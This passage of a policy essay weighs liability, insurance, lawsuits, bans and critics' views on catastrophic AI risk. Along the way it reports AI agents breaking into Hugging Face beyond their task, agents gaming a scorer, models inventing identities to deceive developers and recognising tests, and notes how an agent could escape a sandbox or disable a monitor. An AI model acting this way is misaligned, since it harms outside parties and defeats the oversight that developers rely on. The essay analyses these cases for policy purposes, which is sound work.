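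AB 316 does not create strict liability. A plaintiff must still show that the defendant's conduct caused the harm and, where negligence is the rule, that the defendant was careless. The defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened, or that someone else shares the fault. In a California court, OpenAI could not defend itself against a claim over the July attack on Hugging Face just by showing that no human had told the agents to carry it out. It could still argue that its precautions had been reasonable at the time.

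### The case for relying on existing law

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, thinks existing law will be enough for the next few years. Earlier, in April 2025, he proposed protecting companies that accepted private certification from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. Later that year, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal law, he mentioned a "change of heart" about the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case.

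Ball argues that courts can already hold AI companies to account because these companies lack the protection that federal law has traditionally given to internet services. He would also require companies that spend heavily on AI research to publish how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Companies with widely used language models would have to publish a model specification, which describes how they intend their models to behave. His proposal would bar states for three years from passing new laws aimed at AI in four areas, including algorithmic pricing and mental health. Ball accepts that frontier risks justify some action, but he expects detailed government rules on how to reduce them to cause more problems than they solve.

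Disclosure would make lawsuits more effective, since an injured person could compare what a developer promised with what it did. Ball's plan is also much easier to pass than a licensing system. But it provides a remedy only after harm has happened, and he wrote it before the July incident showed what agents could do outside a laboratory. He may also change his mind again. He writes that, in the long run, the country may have to modify liability for AI profoundly to have a healthy AI industry, which suggests that he might later want developers to pay less.

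### Harm larger than the company

Liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company cannot lose more than it has. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss to the public is $100 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is $10 billion. The table shows how the two figures diverge once the harm exceeds the company's value.

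| Harm, at a 1% chance | Expected loss to the public | Expected loss to a developer worth $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $50 trillion | $500 billion | $10 billion |

A safeguard that removed the $10 trillion risk for $30 billion would be a bargain for the public, but the developer would pay three times what it stood to save. The developer would also have no financial reason to make the disaster less severe unless it could bring the harm below $1 trillion. For example, an emergency system that reduced the damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would save the public an expected $80 billion but would not save the developer any money.

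These figures are close to those of a real company. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic was expected to be worth more than $1 trillion when it listed its shares. Victims could collect much less than that, because market value reflects the profits investors expect, and few investors would expect large profits from a company that had just caused a disaster. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's cash before the listing at about $131 billion, or 1.3% of a $10 trillion loss, and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

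In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil considers the central weakness of the current system to be that nobody could compensate the victims of the largest catastrophes, which he thinks account for most of the expected harm from AI. In the worst case, no victims or courts would survive.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller harm occurs. If a system causes harm that the developer can afford to compensate, in a way that could have ended in catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for that risk to the compensation. The developer would pay while it still had money, and the prospect of paying would encourage caution.

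In the example above, the developer expects to lose $10 billion of the $100 billion, so $90 billion is missing. Suppose that it also has a 10% chance of a near miss that does $1 billion of damage, and that it will not have both the near miss and the catastrophe. To add $90 billion to what the developer expects to lose, a court would have to award $900 billion in punitive damages for the near miss:

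0.10 × $900 billion = $90 billion

A company worth $1 trillion could barely pay this. If the chance of a near miss were only 2%, the award would have to be $4.5 trillion, which the company could not pay. The remedy therefore depends on near misses being much more likely than catastrophes, and it does nothing if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

American courts are also unlikely to award such sums. The Supreme Court decided in 2003 that the Constitution would allow few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation, and $900 billion is 900 times the compensation in this example. An award of nine times the compensation would be $9 billion, which would supply only 1% of the missing $90 billion. A new statute might help, but it could not override a constitutional limit.

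This version would also require a judge or jury to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, though experts disagree about whether the risk exists. One jury might choose 1% and another zero. This weakens the appeal of liability, which was that no official needed to know the right safeguard in advance. Weil's supporters can reply that developers now pay nothing for the part of the risk that exceeds their assets, so even a cautious estimate would improve their incentives.

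Weil says companies might eliminate the warning shots without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. This test is hard to apply to the July break-in. A plaintiff could argue that better alignment training would have reduced both risks. OpenAI could answer that the cheapest way to protect Hugging Face was a better-sealed sandbox, which might do little against a more capable system.

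Large awards could also discourage developers from looking for failures. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that might owe hundreds of billions of dollars for a near miss would have a reason not to review such records. The proposal would probably work only if the law also required companies to search for incidents and report them, and someone checked that they did.

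### What insurers could and could not cover

Weil would also make developers buy insurance. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he gave in February, describes a requirement that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The insurer would then have its own reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. If the law required coverage before a developer could train or release a model, a developer that no insurer would cover could not go ahead. But insurance can also make developers less careful if the premium stays the same whatever they do.

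Few insurers currently want to cover AI risks. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion of investor funds for lawsuits instead. This self-insurance may pay for ordinary claims, but it adds no outside inspector and does not increase what victims could collect after a catastrophe.

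National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to insure the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) dates the company's first public registration statement to 26 October, and the nonprofits' complaint cites a version of 10 November.

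The warning shows that a leading developer is not counting on insurers to pay for a catastrophe. It is not an estimate of how likely one is, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. The insurance market may still grow. National Law Review compares AI with cyber risk, which insurers first covered by accident under general policies, then excluded, and eventually covered with dedicated policies. But insurers could learn to price cyberattacks from many past claims, and there are none for a loss of control.

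Nuclear power offers a model for insuring risks too large for a single insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the operator of an American nuclear plant must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every American operator must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its large reactors, wherever the accident happened. Together, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, operators must also waive most of their usual legal defences, so victims do not need to prove negligence.

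A similar pool for AI would make each developer pay for its rivals' disasters, which would give careful companies a reason to demand that careless ones improve. Nuclear operators already monitor one another through a joint institute, which they set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to inspect their plants.

The $16 billion nuclear pool is far too small for a $10 trillion harm, as it would cover less than a fifth of one per cent. If five AI developers each had to contribute up to $100 billion, their pool would reach $500 billion, or 5% of the harm. The Price-Anderson Act also caps what the industry owes. Once the pool is empty, Congress has to decide who pays, which leaves the public bearing the largest risks. Under an AI law with the same kind of cap, there would still be a point at which a developer stops caring about further harm, though the law would move that point.

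### The cases now before the courts

The private lawsuits against OpenAI come closest to what Shavell and Weil describe, because the plaintiffs want compensation for harm they say has already happened. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, report seven new cases over psychological harm that victims and their families blamed on ChatGPT. A year later OpenAI faced dozens of such claims. In several newer cases, states and nonprofits are also asking judges to restrict future models. None of these claims has been proven.

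Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* lists his claims as deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn of risks and public nuisance, meaning harm to the community's health or safety. On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI, until the trial ends, from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida.

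Uthmeier used OpenAI's own calls for regulation against it. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". He also argues that the state must show only that it is substantially likely to win, without separately proving that the harm would be irreparable, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). But much of his evidence concerns children and misleading marketing, and a judge may see only a weak connection between those and a halt to new models.

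OpenAI replied that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". On 25 September, three days before Uthmeier filed his motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models, so the pause is not evidence that the motion worked. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the motion was still pending in mid-November.

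On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). They were Iowa, Kansas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety, and that ChatGPT encouraged young people to harm themselves and helped users plan violence. The states want penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. No accepted test for this exists, so a judge who granted the order would have to either invent one or effectively ban the work.

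In the broadest case, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November, four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, Irreplaceable Education Fund and The Alliance for Secure AI. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best it had on the day of the complaint. They also want an order that would stop the companies from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

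The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff challenge business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. Two are development practices, namely recursive self-improvement and building AI that matches or far exceeds human ability in general. The other three are deploying systems that could cause a catastrophe, systems that break into outsiders' computers, and systems that their developers may be unable to keep under control.

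Existing law plainly forbids hacking other people's computers. The nonprofits will find it harder to show that developing superintelligence is unlawful, because no California statute prohibits it. To make that case, they also rely on public nuisance law. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reproduces a press release in which their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, says the companies are "knowingly" developing systems that pose catastrophic risk. The complaint quotes warnings by Altman and by Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements could help prove that the companies knew of a danger, but not that any particular model is unsafe.

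American courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017, a California appeals court accepted a public nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes although they knew it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer. The nonprofits rely largely on harm that has not happened yet, whereas the lead paint was already in people's houses.

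They also have to show that the companies' practices have caused them a loss. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development* reports that they argue they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI's harms. California's highest court accepted this kind of loss in a 2023 case against a health insurer. By 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no company had filed a response.

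An order of this kind would give up what made liability attractive, because a judge would have to decide in advance how capable a model may be. The judge would have no agreed way to measure capability and fewer technical staff than an agency. But a court can act without waiting for Congress, and before a disaster that no company could pay for.

Some AI users are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow AI development, according to a CBS News report cited in Bot Mutiny. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same case, a federal judge in California refused to let the SpaceX business separate itself from the other defendants. That ruling did not decide whether the companies broke competition law. If the users win, developers could hardly adopt a shared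 limit like the one Pachocki proposed unless Congress made such agreements legal.

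## The view that no one should build such systems yet

In their suit, the nonprofits ask a judge to freeze AI at its present level. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has studied the alignment of very capable AI for about two decades. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

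### A failure that nobody could correct

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with training. They call a model "grown, not crafted", because developers adjust its weights until its behaviour looks right and never directly choose what it ends up pursuing. They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more surviving children, but people acquired desires that usually led to children, such as appetites for sugar and sex. Once they had the technology, they satisfied those desires with artificial sweeteners and contraception. A model that learns to please its users might likewise acquire a goal that produces pleasing behaviour during training but different behaviour once the model has more options.

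Such a system could kill people without any hostility towards them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch the system off.

Engineers usually learn to control a dangerous technology by studying its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this stops working once a system could defeat everyone who tried to correct it. A misaligned system would also have a reason to behave well while people could still stop it. Developers can test it only during that period, but they need to know what it will do afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach after launch. People might be unable to recover from the first serious failure, so a method of control would have to work the first time anyone relied on it. Since nobody has such a method, Yudkowsky and Soares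 conclude that a developer's first duty is to stop.

### How well the premises hold up

The evidence from 2026 supports a modest version of the premise about training. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents the goal of fooling a scorer, and Anthropic produced similar behaviour by training a model in environments that rewarded cheating. But Anthropic's experiment showed that a developer can identify training that makes a model worse and then repair it, whereas natural selection had no one to check its results. Even thezvi, who considers Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice.

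Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a stronger premise, that any remaining errors would be fatal in a far more capable system. No experiment has tested this. A system that cared a little about people might leave them alive even if it cared more about something else. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that nobody knows how to instil even that much care reliably. That is true, but it shows only that the outcome is uncertain, not that it would be fatal.

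The premise about correction depends on how suddenly systems become too capable to stop. If capabilities rise in small steps, developers may learn something about each new model from the failures of the last, and they can use older models to monitor newer ones. Anthropic was able to undo part of Mythos Preview's training because it noticed the problem early and the model could not prevent the change. But developers do not always notice problems early. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in July, but for days it did not realise what they were doing.

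AISI's tests give some support to each side. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack in the tests, but GPT-6 Astra sometimes did, so the older model's results would have been a poor basis for predicting the newer model's behaviour. However, AISI discovered that Astra could carry out these attacks before its public release. A later section discusses whether such tests can keep working on models that recognise them.

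The case for stopping requires much less certainty than the book's title suggests. Suppose that faster AI progress would save 5 million lives a year through better medicine, so that a year's delay would cost 5 million lives. Losing control would kill all 8 billion people. Delay would then save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of that disaster by more than:

5 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0625%

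That is one chance in 1,600. The numbers are invented and cover only people alive today, but they illustrate how support for a halt can depend on whether it would lower the risk, not just on how large the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could still favour a halt that would lower it even slightly, while someone who puts it at 50% should oppose a halt that merely let a less careful developer build the same system on the same date.

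### What the view asks of each party

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one company stopping alone would achieve little, because another could still build the system. They therefore want every developer to halt, governments to make the halt compulsory and check that developers comply, and researchers to refuse to work on more capable general models.

Some employees of AI companies who share the fear have asked for a law instead of resigning. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names two who support a ban: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. A safety researcher who stays may keep the job from going to someone less worried, but may also help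 the company reach the next model sooner.

MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (the H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023) would have to let it be monitored. People could keep using existing AI applications.

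Chips are sensible to monitor because few companies can make the best ones and large clusters need a great deal of power. But better training methods would weaken the limit. If they halved the computing power needed each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ today (2⁵ = 32). The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence, but research is much harder to monitor than large clusters of chips. Scher and colleagues concede that technical advances could make the agreement less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

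Enforcement could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, as a last resort, states might have to attack a data centre if the host government refused to shut it down. If that government had nuclear weapons, the attack could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent. They consider superintelligence the greater danger, but a government that doubts their premises would have little reason to take that risk.

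The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is far less detailed and has a broad range of supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the statement's signatories. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. People can sign this without accepting that the first failure would kill everyone, so the signatures are poor evidence for that claim.

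A few legislators have turned the idea into bills. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The definition also covers any system that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so.

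The sponsors had narrowed the first definition in the preceding three weeks. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording might have banned some existing models. Even the narrower definition depends on which people a court or agency compares a model with, since a model can outperform most adults on most written tasks long before it outperforms the best specialists.

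The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Casar has said the bill would halt AI that develops new AI in place of people, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Mythos 5 and Astra have both already invented identities to fool software developers, so this ban, read strictly, could cover models that companies already sell.

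The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that amount. Stan reports that the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release.

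The bill's penalties are much harsher than those in any of the state laws. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes prison terms of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers and people acting on their own who recklessly break the law. The government could seize a company's intellectual property and other assets tied to a violation. Companies would also face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

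That last power is hard to reconcile with the argument for the ban. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, officials could not destroy a hostile superintelligence once it existed, and the threat of prison would also come too late. The ban can prevent a loss of control only if it stops developers beforehand, so the rules on precursors and new training runs matter more than the prohibition on superintelligence itself.

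The bill was still in committee in November. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors in September but told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach". By November his group had joined the suit to freeze AI capabilities.

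### Amodei's reply

In his November essay, which Common Dreams quotes, Amodei rejects a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not do so safely.

The first reason applies mainly to a halt that some parties don't join. thezvi takes Amodei to mean an American pause without China, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. Amodei has already partly agreed, saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The release also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind,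 said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing.

An agreement that bound everyone would address the worry about authoritarian states, provided each side could catch the other cheating. It would not make the halt politically feasible. The Sanders–Casar bill would also pause American development before any such agreement existed. Under the bill, the new department would seek one with the State Department's help, and the sponsors also want to use export controls. If talks took a year, Chinese developers could close most or all of a lead that Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's premises would reply that winning the race is worthless if the winner also loses control of the AI.

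President Trump's position makes an early agreement unlikely. He told the UN in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. But he was proposing "superintelligence" as a new name for all AI, so the remark is weak evidence of his attitude to systems beyond human control.

Amodei's point about benefits would still apply if every country joined a halt on new frontier models. Existing models would stay in use, but patients whom a faster discovery might have saved would die in the meantime. How much weight this deserves depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, as in the calculation above.

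That leaves Amodei's belief that companies can build such systems safely, and thezvi finds no explanation of why he holds it or why he expects to find out in time if it is wrong. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, in an essay that Common Dreams also describes, extend this doubt to regulators. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time could let companies continue dangerously with official approval. If they are right, the power to block unsafe models that Amodei supports would do much less than he hopes. However, they do not show that the next model is dangerous, and a government that stopped every model it could not prove safe would also stop some harmless ones.

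### A permanent ban or a pause with conditions

Proposals to stop AI development differ in what would allow it to resume. In 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders signed an open letter asking developers to pause for at least six months. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes its terms.

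| Proposal | What would stop | What would let it resume |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of the most powerful models | At least six months passing |
| Data centre moratorium bill | Building or upgrading AI data centres | A comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the moratorium |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
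| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations and research towards superintelligence | The ability to continue without catastrophic risk |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Development of systems above 10²⁵ operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | A new act of Congress |

The Sanders–Casar pause could end without any progress on alignment, because hiring officials and writing rules would be enough to lift it. The Statement's condition requires scientific progress, which could take decades, and doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus existed. Such a condition gives companies a reason to fund safety research, and an equally strong reason to persuade whoever judges the research that the work is finished.

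A permanent ban removes that temptation, but its supporters have to explain why people should not build superintelligence even if researchers learn to control it. One possible reason is that no company should hold so much power. Yudkowsky and Soares instead want a halt that lasts only until humanity is much better prepared, and Yudkowsky has suggested that people with enhanced intelligence might one day solve the alignment problem.

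A pause can also make the restart more dangerous. If chip makers and researchers kept improving their products and methods while large training runs stopped, the first new model afterwards could be a much bigger leap than usual, with no intermediate models for developers to learn from. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would restrict chips and research as well as training. The Sanders–Casar pause would apparently let researchers keep improving their methods on models below 10²⁵ operations, as long as those models showed none of the banned characteristics.

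## The view that the danger is overstated or lies elsewhere

Several prominent critics doubt the view, shared by people who want a halt and people who want regulation, that developers are on the way to building something dangerous. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks today's methods cannot produce a system capable of taking over. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly enough for people to adapt. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and the Trump administration think slowing developers down would do more harm than AI will.

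### LeCun and the jet engine

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded his own company, AMI Labs. In 2023 he compared making superintelligence safe with making a turbojet safe in 1930. Nobody had built a turbojet yet, so nobody could know how one would fail. Engineers made jets reliable later, while building and improving them. If superintelligence is similar, anyone designing safeguards for it now has to guess how it will work.

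LeCun expects that machine to differ greatly from today's language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that in September he called such models very limited and no viable route to human-like intelligence. He is working on systems that build an internal picture of their surroundings and use it to predict what will happen next. In a 2022 paper he proposed giving such a system some penalties that it cannot change. It would estimate the penalty for each possible plan and choose the plan with the lowest, so a plan that broke a safety limit would carry too high a penalty to be chosen.

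If he is right, some current safety work will be wasted. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would be useless on a system that plans without words. But the alignment problem would remain in another form, because someone would have to write the system's cost functions. Assigning a high cost to attacking other people's computers works only if the system recognises an attack, and in one of Anthropic's incidents Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real attack was a simulation.

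The history of jets is also less reassuring than LeCun suggests. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954, and investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue. Engineers could learn from those crashes because the damage was limited, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the damage from superintelligence would be limited. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports LeCun's answer, given at an October event in Seoul, that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system able to dominate people will not appear suddenly. He added that AI development is safer than building jets, provided developers have proper safety standards.

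LeCun said at the same event that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software. Those exceptions are large. In mathematics, OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts that claim to answer 377 open questions, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. Skill with software matters even more for human control, because an agent would need it to escape a sandbox, disable a monitor or copy itself. Even if LeCun is right that language models will never understand the physical world as people do, an agent built on one could still become very hard to stop.

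In an interview (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), Yann LeCun blamed the recent incidents on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and said the agents had done exactly what people asked. A better sandbox would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had not asked its agents to break into another company, and better sandboxes would not remove their tendency to go beyond a task.

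LeCun thinks developers owe the public competent cybersecurity and training that stops models from giving dangerous answers, and that whoever eventually builds a more capable kind of system would have to make it safe. Leaving that work until then would do little harm if he is right about the technology, but if he is wrong, today's developers will have to do it themselves, with less time.

### AI as a normal technology

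In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but remained tools that people controlled. They reject treating AI as a separate species. Narayanan told the podcast host Yascha Mounk, in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that they are "not AI skeptics" and that existential risk deserves research. He expects AI's largest effects to take decades.

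They expect this because, once a better model exists, a company has to turn it into a product, customers have to adopt the product, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because they had to redesign their buildings. Each of these steps gives people time to notice faults. A hospital, for example, would want to see an AI system handle minor decisions reliably before trusting it with serious ones.

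Their view also changes who should prevent harm. Suppose a criminal asks a model for a polite email about an unpaid invoice. The model cannot tell whether the invoice is real, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender and any link in the email. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that building a model nobody can misuse is like building a computer nobody can use for bad things. They think developers and the organisations that deploy AI should share the main responsibility for preventing accidents, and that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them.

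The evidence on adoption still supports this view. Mint's columnist contrasts AI's new mathematics with a bank chatbot that cannot sort out a failed transfer, and finds that mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly. Resilience also worked in one of the summer's incidents, when a GitHub maintainer refused malicious code from AISI's test agent and protected the project's users after AISI's own safeguards had failed. But many maintainers are volunteers, and a policy that relies on them should also pay for their work.

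The July incident is harder to fit into their account. Slow adoption delays harm from using AI in hospitals and banks, but it did not delay an attack by an unreleased model during a test. Nobody had decided to trust those agents with access to Hugging Face. OpenAI was both the developer and the only organisation using the model, so no separate deployer could have caught the problem.

In his July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks that may be near. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an August essay that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research, based on early evidence from two case studies. In the underlying study, by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), agents did all the engineering on questions from unpublished papers, but the papers'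 authors rejected both results. The study covers only two cases, and developers have released stronger models since.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless joined several of the people who wrote it in publishing a list of points on which they agreed, including that alignment is unsolved and that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are worthwhile. Developers would therefore have substantial obligations to the public even if AI proves to be a normal technology.

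### Rules that could do more harm than the risk

Huang and President Trump both oppose new rules for AI developers but describe the danger differently. Trump has called the alarm a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would benefit only China, according to Cyprus Mail. NDTV Profit's *AI Doomsday By 2030?* (2026) reports that Huang disagrees with the word "hoax" and considers safety a serious engineering problem.

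People who hold this view argue that delay is sure to do harm, while the catastrophe is speculative. Trump expects AI to matter more than the Industrial Revolution, so a country that fell behind would lose a great deal. Supporters also argue that the law already deals with companies that cause damage. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, Huang names the laws on product liability and unauthorised entry and wants courts to apply those first. Whiteside reports in *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation* that Huang would accept new rules once someone had shown a gap in the existing ones.

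Huang still expects a lot of developers. In October he said he would accept no cybersecurity incidents, and that better containment and monitoring could have prevented those so far (Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*). Newsbeast's *Δεν είναι αλήθεια ότι η AI θα είναι το τέλος* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company that knows it will cause harm must stop immediately. The company itself would decide when it had reached that point. If it decided wrongly, the people it harmed would have to sue, and would bear any losses they could not recover.

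The July incident suggests that existing law already has the kind of gap Huang asks for. The main American law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, so Hugging Face would have to rely on a negligence claim. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that strict European rules on product liability take effect on 9 December. But they compensate only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them.

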